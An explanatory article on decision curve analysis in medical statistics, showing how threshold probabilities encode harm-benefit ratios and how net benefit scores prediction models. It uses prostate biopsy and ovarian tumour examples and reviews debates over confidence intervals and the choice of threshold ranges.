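# Decision curve analysis and threshold probabilities as elicited harm-benefit ratios

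## What is a threshold probability, and why does it express a ratio of harms?

Decision curve analysis is a method for judging whether people would make better decisions by acting on a diagnostic test or a statistical prediction model. Its central quantity is the threshold probability, t, which is the lowest risk of a bad outcome at which a decision-maker would act. A patient who would accept an operation at a 10% risk of cancer, but refuse it at 9%, has a threshold probability of 10%. Medical statisticians care about this number because it contains a value judgement. Anyone who acts on uncertain information will sometimes act needlessly and sometimes fail to act when action would have helped. Under the usual assumptions of decision theory, a person's threshold indicates how much worse they consider one of these errors than the other.

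The same judgement arises outside medicine. A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for danger and triggers a response such as blocking or human review. Whoever sets its cut-off has to choose between missing more dangers and blocking more harmless requests. Medicine has a longer record of asking people what trade-off they would accept, and the standard example is the prostate biopsy.

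### One decision and its four outcomes

A man has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise in prostate cancer, and the result is high. Doctors generally advise men with a value of about 3 ng/mL or more to have a biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. The biopsy is invasive and painful and carries a risk of sepsis, but if the man declines it, he may leave a lethal tumour to grow.

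His choice can end in four ways. If he has the biopsy, he is a true positive when he has high-grade cancer and a false positive when he doesn't. If he declines, he is a false negative when he has the cancer and a true negative when he doesn't. "Positive" here means only that someone acts, whatever the action is.

Three measures determine how many men in a group have each of these outcomes. Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a study with a prevalence of 10% and a test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 men, 100 have high-grade cancer, and the test flags 40 of them and misses 60. It also flags 90 of the 900 men without high-grade cancer, who then have a needless biopsy, and doesn't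 flag the other 810.

The three measures do not determine whether finding 40 cancers is worth 90 needless biopsies. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a clinic deciding whether to adopt a new test that raises specificity by 10% but lowers sensitivity by 5%. The answer depends on the harm of missing a case relative to the harm of treating someone unnecessarily, and a table of test results contains no information about either harm.

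Many prediction models return a probability for each patient instead of a yes or no, so they can also be judged on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the men to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the cancer. In their guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a good model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank the men in the right order, but a man whose real risk was 40% would be told it was 4%, and would probably not have the biopsy he needed. A threshold refers to real risk, so a doctor can compare a predicted risk with it only if the prediction is close to the real risk.

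### From a risk to a ratio

At a 1% risk of high-grade cancer, doctor and patient would presumably agree not to do a biopsy, and at 99% they would agree to do one. The guide has the reader raise the risk from the low end and lower it from the high end until the doctor is no longer sure. The doctor in the example would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so the threshold is 10%.

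Suppose ten men each have a risk of exactly 10%, the doctor's threshold. If the doctor biopsies all of them, on average one will have the cancer and nine will have been biopsied needlessly. Because the doctor has no preference at the threshold between biopsying these men and leaving them alone, the benefit to the one must equal the total harm to the nine. The harm of one needless biopsy is therefore a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

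The algebra makes this exact. Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021), in *Tailored Bayes*, start by giving each of the four outcomes a utility, a number that is higher the better the outcome: U(TP), U(FP), U(FN) and U(TN) for the true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a man with risk p:

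- acting has the expected utility p × U(TP) + (1 − p) × U(FP)
- not acting has the expected utility p × U(FN) + (1 − p) × U(TN)

The threshold t is the value of p at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms for men with the disease on one side and for men without it on the other gives

t × [U(TP) − U(FN)] = (1 − t) × [U(TN) − U(FP)]

The first bracket is the benefit, B: how much better off a man with the disease is if the doctor acts. The second is the harm, H: how much worse off a man without the disease is for having had the intervention. So t × B = (1 − t) × H, and therefore

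t/(1 − t) = H/B, or equivalently t = H/(H + B)

The left-hand side, t/(1 − t), is the odds corresponding to probability t, and H/B is the harm-benefit ratio. The inverse of this ratio, (1 − t)/t, is the exchange rate, the number of false positives a person would accept for one more true positive. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same formula more directly from a profit P for each diseased person treated and a loss L for each healthy person treated. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected profit, p × P, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p exceeds L/(L + P).

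*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) gives a worked example that assigns a utility to each outcome of the biopsy decision. For a man without high-grade cancer, the utility is 1 if he has no biopsy and 0.95 if he has one. For a man with high-grade cancer, it is 0.8 if the cancer is found and 0.35 if it is missed. The harm of a needless biopsy is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the benefit of finding a cancer is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, which is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. At a risk of 10%, both choices have an expected utility of 0.935. At 5%, expected utility is higher without a biopsy (0.9675 versus 0.9425), and at 20% it is higher with one (0.92 versus 0.87).

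(The example as published prints the odds formula upside down and gets 9 where it should get 1/9, as a reader noted in the comments. Odds of 9 would mean a threshold of 90%. The final figure of 10% is nevertheless correct.)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A man who put the harm of a needless biopsy at 0.01 and the benefit of finding a cancer at 0.09 would also have a threshold of 10%, though he sees far less at stake on both sides. The threshold loses that information, but it is practical because nobody has to specify the four utilities, which Karapanagiotis and colleagues count as the method's main advantage. In practice there may be many more than four. A fuller biopsy tree, with low-grade cancers and with minor and major complications, would have twelve outcomes, and a single threshold would replace the separate utilities needed for each.

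### What counts as the benefit

The benefit in this ratio is what acting gains for someone who has the disease, which is usually less than the whole harm of the disease. In the biopsy example, a man with a missed cancer is 0.65 worse off than a healthy man who had no biopsy. The biopsy recovers only 0.45 of that, because a man whose cancer is found still has cancer and faces surgery or radiotherapy that can damage urinary, bowel and sexual function. Mistakenly using 0.65 as the benefit would give a threshold of about 7% and an exchange rate of 13 instead of 9.

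The gap can be much wider when treatment works poorly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg consider a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it. They treat the two events as equally harmful. Among 100 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents ten heart attacks and causes one serious side effect, a net gain of nine. Among 100 people who would not have had a heart attack, it causes one serious side effect and has no benefit. The harm-benefit ratio is therefore 1:9 and the threshold 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the net gain would be 19 and the threshold 5%. The threshold would fall only because the drug worked better, since a heart attack would be just as bad and the harm of a false positive would still equal one hundredth of a heart attack.

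Clinical papers often describe this ratio more loosely than the mathematics defines it. Vickers and his co-authors describe a 10% threshold as the view that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes a 5% threshold as meaning that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Both statements are correct if the harm of a missed case is measured relative to finding and treating that same case, but not if it is measured relative to being healthy.

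### Converting between thresholds and ratios

| Threshold probability (t) | Harm-benefit ratio, t/(1 − t) | Exchange rate, (1 − t)/t |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1:4 | 4 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 9 |
| 5% | 1:19 | 19 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 999 |

A 10% threshold corresponds to nine false positives for each true positive. It is often misread as ten, which is the total number of biopsies per cancer found, including the one that finds the cancer. The error hardly matters at a 1% threshold, where it gives 100 instead of 99, but it matters more at 20%, where it gives five instead of four.

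The conversion applies to groups as well as to individual patients. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives a hypothetical example of a guideline team that consults patients about heart attacks and then recommends aggressive treatment whenever the risk of death within 30 days is above 2%. By choosing that threshold, the team implicitly judges the benefit of correctly treating one patient to be equal to the harm of unnecessarily treating 49.

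At a threshold of 50%, harm and benefit are equal. Vickers and colleagues thought in 2008 that few men would insist on a 50% risk before having a biopsy, since this would make an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. The formula t = H/(H + B) also explains the extremes. As the harm of a false positive approaches zero, so does t, and it makes sense to act on the slightest suspicion. The 2019 guide considers a threshold of 2 or 3% a stretch for prostate biopsy but plausible for skin biopsy, which is far less risky. As the benefit approaches zero, t approaches 1. A doctor with no useful treatment to offer would need to be practically certain of the disease before imposing even a small harm, and would have hardly any reason to act even then. Rousson and Zumbrunn exclude both extremes by assuming that the threshold is strictly between 0 and 1.

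### Where the idea came from

The problem of weighing false alarms against missed events is older than its medical use. In July 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. He had warned of a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that within two months the scientist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

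The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied in *Science* that November with two measures. For the first, he imagined that an infallible witness had answered some of the questions and an utterly ignorant one the rest, and the score was the share answered by the infallible witness. Finley's score was 0.523. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) shows that the formula is identical to the index Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one and doesn't account for how much harm the errors cause.

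Peirce's second measure is the average profit per prediction. It multiplies the number of true positives by the profit from each, subtracts the number of false positives times the loss from each, and divides the result by the number of predictions. By this measure, Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms were better than issuing no warnings only if the profit from a correct warning was more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false one. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

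The threshold entered medicine through work on treatment decisions. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer compared the expected utilities of treating and not treating, much as in the derivation above, and solved for the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent. Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering a test first. Because a test has risks and can be wrong, it is worth doing only in a middle range of probabilities. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold and treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold. Both papers start with estimates of the benefits and risks and use them to calculate the probability at which to act.

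Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin reversed this approach in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted to compare prediction models in a way that took account of clinical consequences but required only the data set on which the models had been tested. Such a data set typically records the predictions and who turned out to have the disease, but not how much harm a needless operation does to a patient. They therefore started from the threshold and treated it as informative of how the patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. They replaced the ratio of loss to profit in Peirce's formula with the odds of the threshold, t/(1 − t), and obtained the score now known as net benefit. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues, who applied the method to breast radiotherapy in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019), call this substitution an important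 assumption. That description is fair, because the equality follows from algebra for someone who maximises expected utility, but whether a real patient's stated threshold obeys it is an empirical question.

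## How does decision curve analysis turn a threshold into a score for a model?

Decision curve analysis scores a model by its net benefit. This is the number of true positives per person examined, minus a deduction for false positives:

net benefit = (true positives/n) − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people in the study and t/(1 − t) is the harm-benefit ratio. At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

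### One number as cut-off and weight

The threshold t sets the weight in the formula. If a model predicts a risk for each patient, the analyst also uses t to classify patients, counting those with a risk of t or more as positive. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, justify using the threshold in both ways on grounds of consistency. A urologist with a threshold of 10% should use it both to decide whom to biopsy and to weigh needless biopsies against cancers found. A yes-or-no test has its own cut-off, so the threshold sets only the weight.

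Rousson and Zumbrunn show what can happen when a model's cut-off differs from the threshold that sets the weight. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, and fitted a model with sex, age, body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure. They fixed the model's cut-off at 30.6%, where sensitivity plus specificity was highest. This suited a decision-maker whose own threshold was close to 30.6%. As the threshold moved away from that value in either direction, the model's net benefit soon dropped below that of treating everyone or treating no one, although its predictions hadn't changed.

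Another measure, expected cost, deliberately separates the two roles. The researcher states how bad each kind of error is, then searches the data for the cut-off with the lowest expected cost. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculated both measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false positive, net benefit uses a cut-off of 10%, but expected cost was lowest at 6%. ADNEX had underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, and the lower cut-off presumably made up for some of that. Net benefit uses the 10% cut-off even when the predictions are too low, much as a doctor would who didn't know about the underestimation.

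### The biopsy example, scored

A net benefit means little until it is set beside what doctors could achieve without the model. Treating no one produces no true positives and no false positives, so "treat none" scores zero at every threshold. "Treat all" finds every case but also treats every non-case, and its score is

net benefit of treat all = prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

When t is close to zero, the score for treating everyone is close to the prevalence, which is the highest score any strategy can reach. It falls as t rises, reaches zero where t equals the prevalence, and then becomes more and more negative. Treating everyone and treating no one are both used in practice. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues note that urologists routinely biopsy all men with a raised PSA and don't routinely biopsy men with a low PSA, even though some of those men also have high-grade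 cancer.

Among 1,000 men, the guide's imaginary test led to 40 true positives and 90 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.030. Biopsying all 1,000 men would produce 100 true positives and 900 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9 = 0. The same sums at three thresholds give:

| Threshold probability | Weight on a false positive | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of treat all | Net benefit of treat none |
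|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.0175 | −0.125 | 0 |

A doctor with a threshold of 5% should ignore the test and biopsy everyone, because at that threshold the 60 cancers the test misses outweigh the 810 needless biopsies it avoids. The test is the same in every row of the table, but at thresholds of 10% and 20% it is the best of the three policies.

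Net benefit is measured in true positives. A score of 0.030 is worth as much as finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Where the usual practice is to treat everyone, the guide recommends reporting interventions avoided instead. This figure is the model's advantage in net benefit over treating everyone, multiplied by the exchange rate. At a threshold of 10%, that is (0.030 − 0) × 9 = 0.27, or 27 biopsies avoided per 100 men, with no net loss of cancers found.

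The word "net" matters because the test misses some cancers. Compared with biopsying all 100 men, using the test avoids 87 biopsies, 81 in men without high-grade cancer and six in men with it. At an exchange rate of nine needless biopsies per missed cancer, the six missed cancers offset 54 of the 81 needless biopsies avoided, which leaves 27. A doctor with a 10% threshold should therefore consider the test exactly as good as a policy that spared 27 men a needless biopsy and missed no cancers. A patient who heard only the figure of 27 could easily think the test was safer than it is.

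### Drawing and reading the curve

A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds that the investigators consider reasonable. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a threshold probability t.
2. Count as positive every patient whose predicted risk is at least t, and count how many of them have the disease and how many don't.
3. Calculate the net benefit, with t/(1 − t) as the weight on false positives.
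4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other thresholds in the range.
5. Do the same for every other model or test in the study, and for treat all and treat none.

The threshold goes on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best. In the paper's example, 25 of 100 men with a raised PSA have high-grade cancer, and a new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. The marker's line is below the line for biopsying everyone until the threshold reaches about 11%, and above it after that. A doctor who would biopsy at a 5% risk should therefore disregard the marker, and one who would wait for 20% should use it. The paper also plots a hypothetical prediction model that has the highest line at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so doctors could use it without first settling on a threshold within that range.

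Lines on a decision curve can be compared only at the same threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), which compares decision curves with plots of expected cost, points out that net benefit gives a correctly classified case a weight of 1 at every threshold, while the weight on non-cases varies. The biopsy test's score halves between thresholds of 5% and 20% because each false positive counts for more, not because the test performs worse. The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of the treatment, so it can't be read from the curve. The guide reports that investigators have sometimes made this mistake, finding a model superior between 30% and 40% and concluding that patients should accept treatment above that risk.

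In classical decision theory, any gain in net benefit is worth having. But a test can itself be expensive, unpleasant or risky, so the method allows a deduction for "test harm". Investigators state the largest number of tests they would do to find one true case if the test were perfect, and subtract the reciprocal from the net benefit. For magnetic resonance imaging of the prostate, Vickers and colleagues suggest about 30 scans, which gives a test harm of 1/30, or 0.033. If the test in the biopsy example did that much harm, its net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 0.030 to −0.003, and the doctor would do better without it.

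### How a model that ranks patients well can still do harm

A common measure of a model's quality is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can be high even if all of them are much too low.

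Net benefit depends on whether the predicted risks are correct. Suppose a model divides the 1,000 men into 250 with a 28% risk of high-grade cancer and 750 with a 4% risk, and that both figures are correct. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would biopsy only the first group, finding 70 cancers and doing 180 needless biopsies. The model's net benefit is 0.061, compared with 0.053 for biopsying everyone. If all the predictions were a tenth of what they should be, as in the guide's example, the predicted risks would be 2.8% and 0.4%, and the doctor would biopsy nobody. The net benefit would fall to zero, and the patients would have been better off if the doctor had biopsied everyone without using the model.

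Predictions that are too high do harm at the other end of the range. If the model put the lower-risk group at 25% instead of 4%, it would still rank the men in the same order. But a doctor with a threshold of 20% would then biopsy all 1,000, for a net benefit of −0.125 instead of the 0.025 achieved with correct predictions.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, derives exact conditions for when this happens. Following a model and treating no one have the same result for every patient the model leaves unflagged, so any difference between the two policies must come from the flagged patients. Let s be the share of patients who are flagged and r the share of flagged patients who have the disease. True positives are then s × r of the whole group and false positives s × (1 − r). Putting these into the formula gives

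net benefit = s × (r − t)/(1 − t)

A model has positive net benefit, and so beats treating no one, only if the event rate among the patients it flags (r) exceeds the threshold probability (t).

Following the model and treating everyone differ only for the unflagged patients. If u is the share of unflagged patients who have the disease, the model's advantage over treat all is

(1 − s) × (t − u)/(1 − t)

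So a model beats treat all when the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold.

These two conditions let us calculate the useful range of a yes-or-no test directly from its results. In the biopsy example, 40 of the 130 flagged men (31%) have high-grade cancer, as do 60 of the 870 unflagged men (6.9%). The test is better than both default policies for anyone whose threshold is between 6.9% and 31%. In the 2016 example, three of the 28 men with a negative marker (10.7%) had cancer, so the marker's line crossed the treat-all line at about 11%.

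Miscalibration can violate either condition. A model that overestimates risk flags people whose real risk is below the threshold, which may lower the event rate among the flagged to below t. This is most likely when the threshold is higher than the prevalence. A model that underestimates risk fails to flag people who should have been treated, which may raise the event rate among the unflagged to above t. This is most likely when the threshold is lower than the prevalence.

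Published models have failed in both ways. In 2011, Nam and colleagues compared two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so the standard statistics left it unclear whether a doctor should use either model. The decision curve showed that neither model did better than biopsying every man with a raised PSA unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require so high a risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. In a British study of cardiovascular disease, the Framingham score had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, which by Hoessly's first condition means that the event rate among the people it flagged was no higher than that threshold.

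Miscalibration doesn't always do harm, however, because the predictions only have to be good enough to put patients on the right side of the threshold. ADNEX underestimated risk in almost all the women in the validation study, but both conditions still held at the 10% threshold. Of the 578 women it flagged, 414 had a malignant tumour (72%), and of the 316 it didn't flag, 20 did (6%). Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

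A model can also pass both tests for a whole population but fail them for groups within it. Hoessly constructs a case with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for half of these people and 20% for the other half, and both predictions are correct on average. But the ten men with a predicted risk of 80% have a real risk of only 40%, and the ten women with a predicted risk of 20% have a real risk of 60%. The men would do better if doctors treated none of them, and the women if doctors treated all of them, but a decision curve for the whole population would not reveal this.

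### The dispute over confidence intervals

Net benefit is an estimate from a sample, so another sample would give a somewhat different curve. Researchers usually report this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, but they disagree about whether a decision curve should have one.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* that a choice between two options generally shouldn't depend on whether the difference between them is statistically significant. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. In past data, one bus arrived in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician still has to take one of them, and it would be odd not to choose the one with the better record. A doctor is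 in the same position, because the patient will either have a biopsy or not.

They then work out what would happen if researchers insisted on statistical significance. Their hypothetical study has 600 men, a prevalence of 25%, and a model with an AUC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, which is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men. Most experts would call this model useful, but the difference just misses significance (p = 0.058), and the study would need to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of detecting it. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

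These numbers are a good argument against requiring statistical significance before using a model. The 5% figure supports that argument less than it seems to, though, because a study needs an enormous sample when the difference to be detected is tiny. At that threshold, then, it can hardly matter to patients whether the doctor uses the model or biopsies everyone.

Critics of the bus example question its relevance more than its logic. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2023) points out that replacing an established standard of care too early can cause losses that patients, hospitals and whole health systems may be unable to recover. Someone averse to that risk has a reason to wait for better evidence even when the new model has the higher estimate. Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in 2019 that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, and that confidence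 intervals matter most where the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers himself co-wrote a 2008 paper that gave a method for calculating the intervals and suggested they might help where a model would change well-accepted practice. The 2023 paper he co-wrote replies that nobody, including Vickers and his co-authors, has produced a worked example in which an interval improved the decision.

A doctor deciding on a biopsy can't wait for another study, but a hospital deciding whether to buy software, retrain staff and abandon a familiar rule usually can, and its patients will get the existing treatment in the meantime. An ordinary decision curve doesn't include delay as an option or count the cost of switching, though decision theory can do both.

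The two camps mostly agree on what to report instead. Both favour calculating the probability that a model is the best available strategy, which is easier to interpret than an interval around a curve. Both also recommend value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much net benefit decision-makers can expect to lose because they don't know for certain which strategy is best. If the loss is large, another study is worth funding. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses both ideas to plan studies. For example, researchers can choose a sample size that gives them a 90% chance of identifying the best strategy. Hoessly still advises adding confidence bands. That seems reasonable as long as readers don't take a band that overlaps the treat-all curve as proof that the model is useless, especially in samples with very few events,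 where the estimates are least stable.

### Where the method stands in reporting guidance

By 2023, close to 2,000 papers a year used the term "decision curve analysis" in their abstracts. Official guidance has also moved toward the method. Hoessly lists TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for clinical prediction models that use traditional regression or machine learning, among the guidelines that explicitly recommend, or at least mention, decision curve analysis or net benefit. The original 2015 TRIPOD checklist did so only implicitly.

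In December 2025, Van Calster and colleagues published *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. This guidance assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no set of wrong predictions can be expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the harms of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, including net benefit. Only the F1 score meets neither. It is popular in machine learning and combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are real.

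ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters. When the researchers recalibrated the model so that its predictions fitted the observed risks better, accuracy, F1 and nearly all the other summary measures of classification got worse. Anyone relying on those measures would have concluded that recalibration had made the model worse.

The guidance lists four things as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve. It argues that good ranking and calibration alone can't justify a claim that a model will help with decisions. Its endorsement of decision curve analysis is not independent, since its co-authors include Vickers, who co-invented the method, and Steyerberg, who has long promoted it. The 2024 preprint also recommends confidence intervals wherever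 possible, except for measures of clinical utility, which it calls "a topic of recent debate".

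## Why use a range of thresholds, and what does the range leave undecided?

A decision curve covers a range of thresholds because doctors and patients often disagree about the right one. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, imagine a consensus that anyone with more than a 20% risk of a cardiovascular event in the next five years should take statins. Researchers then wouldn't need a curve, because they could compare models by their net benefit at 20% alone.

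If one strategy has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, people don't need to agree on a harm-benefit ratio before choosing it. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would accept 19 false positives for one more true positive, while a doctor with a threshold of 40% would accept only 1.5. These ratios differ by a factor of nearly 13, but both doctors would do better with ADNEX than with either default policy.

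A single ratio would be much harder to defend than a range. Suppose that 95% of women whose ovarian cancer is missed die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found and 5% of those who have a needless operation. The benefit of a true positive is then 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of a false positive is 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Critics could dispute these percentages, object that they count a blood clot as equal to a death, or prefer the 10% threshold used earlier for the same model. But 6% and 10% are both between 5% and 40%, so choosing one over the other doesn't change the conclusion about ADNEX.

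Even when a range of thresholds is enough to choose a model, whether a woman should have surgery can still depend on her own threshold. A woman with a predicted risk of 8%, for example, should have surgery if her threshold is 6% but not if it is 10%.

### When the curves cross

The hypothetical biopsy test is better than both default policies for thresholds between 6.9% and 31%. If reasonable thresholds run from 7% to 20%, everyone should use the test. If they start at 5%, the curves cross inside the range, and the choice depends on the harm-benefit ratio. The remaining question is whether 5% is a reasonable threshold for a biopsy.

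People may find it easier to agree on a range of thresholds than on a single one. Those who can't choose between 5% and 20% may still agree that some values are absurd. A tutorial from MSKCC, the New York cancer centre where Vickers works, first plots a curve over a wide range and then narrows it, because a patient is unlikely to demand a 50% risk of cancer before accepting a biopsy. But choosing the two ends of the range is still a value judgement, and an investigator who wants a model to succeed can leave out the thresholds at which it fails. In *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023), Vickers therefore advises investigators to specify a limited range in advance.

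In *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, Capogrosso and Vickers (2019) examined 50 published decision curve analyses and found that 54% had not selected an appropriate range of thresholds. They also found that 92% had interpreted their results correctly, and took this as evidence that the method is clear and intuitive. But people can read a curve correctly and still draw unhelpful conclusions if the threshold is unsuitable. For example, a correct reading at an 80% threshold tells a patient nothing useful about a biopsy. Only 81% of the articles clearly reported which clinical decision was at issue. In the others, readers would have had little basis for judging whether any range was reasonable.

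### Why the data can't supply the threshold

A more serious error is taking the threshold from the curve itself. Vickers shows a decision curve for a model that predicts the result of a cancer biopsy, and warns that some investigators would use it to recommend the model with thresholds of 25% to 50%. Typical thresholds for biopsy are around 10%, where the model does worse than biopsying everyone, so doctors shouldn't use it. Vickers adds that an investigator might ignore this and report that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities", which would be true but wouldn't help anyone deciding about a biopsy.

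Kerr and colleagues warn that a decision curve cannot identify the right threshold, because the data used to draw it contain no information about the harms and benefits of treatment. They add that some people mistakenly choose the threshold where net benefit is highest, which leads to very low thresholds because the curve usually falls as the threshold rises. Others choose the threshold where the model is furthest above the default policies, which tends to be high.

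For a well-calibrated model, that largest gap occurs where the threshold equals the prevalence. As the threshold rises, the model's lead over treat all grows and its lead over treat none shrinks. Its lead over the better of the two is therefore greatest where treat all and treat none have the same net benefit, which is at the prevalence. Searching for the largest gap only shows how common the disease was in the sample.

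Contrary to three common myths, a statistician cannot calculate the best threshold from the data, the threshold is not part of the model, and risk groups are not more useful than the risks themselves. Choosing the cut-off that minimises the number of errors, for example, implicitly treats a false positive and a missed case as equally bad, and another sample from the same population might give a different cut-off. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the accepted thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a US government task force later raised them, but neither change affected the accuracy of any model's predictions. With risk groups, two patients with nearly identical risks can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, while a patient just above it gets the same label as one who almost certainly has the disease. Ready-made groups do help in emergencies, when there is no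 time to discuss the patient's preferences.

Machine learning researchers routinely treat false positives and false negatives as equally harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Ranking models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit with a harm-benefit ratio of 1:1.

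### How recent papers choose their ranges

Clinical papers from 2025 and 2026 justify their ranges in several ways that have nothing to do with harm. In the clearest case, *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the "reasonable interval" as the thresholds between the points where the model's own curve crossed those of the two default policies. The model can hardly fail a test over this interval, because the interval contains only the thresholds at which it outperformed both policies.

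*Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* centres its range of thresholds on the prevalence, 67.5%, and extends it by 20 percentage points in each direction. A threshold of 67.5% implies that a false positive does about twice as much harm as a true positive does good. This is hard to believe for a screening test, where a false positive presumably leads to little more than a further assessment. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports an "optimum" net benefit at a threshold of about 50% and concludes that the model is most useful there. But a 50% threshold would mean that finding a metastasis does only as much good as a false positive does harm.

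Other researchers conclude too much from a wide range, or take a limit from an earlier paper. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model* reports a benefit for patients with ulcerative colitis at thresholds from 6% to 90% and treats this as evidence of clinical utility. At a threshold of 90%, one false positive would cancel out nine true positives. In a Dutch validation of PsyMetRiC, a calculator of metabolic risk for young people with psychosis, the researchers took their upper limit of 35% from the paper that introduced the model. This makes the two studies comparable, but whether the limit is justified still depends on the first paper's reason for choosing it.

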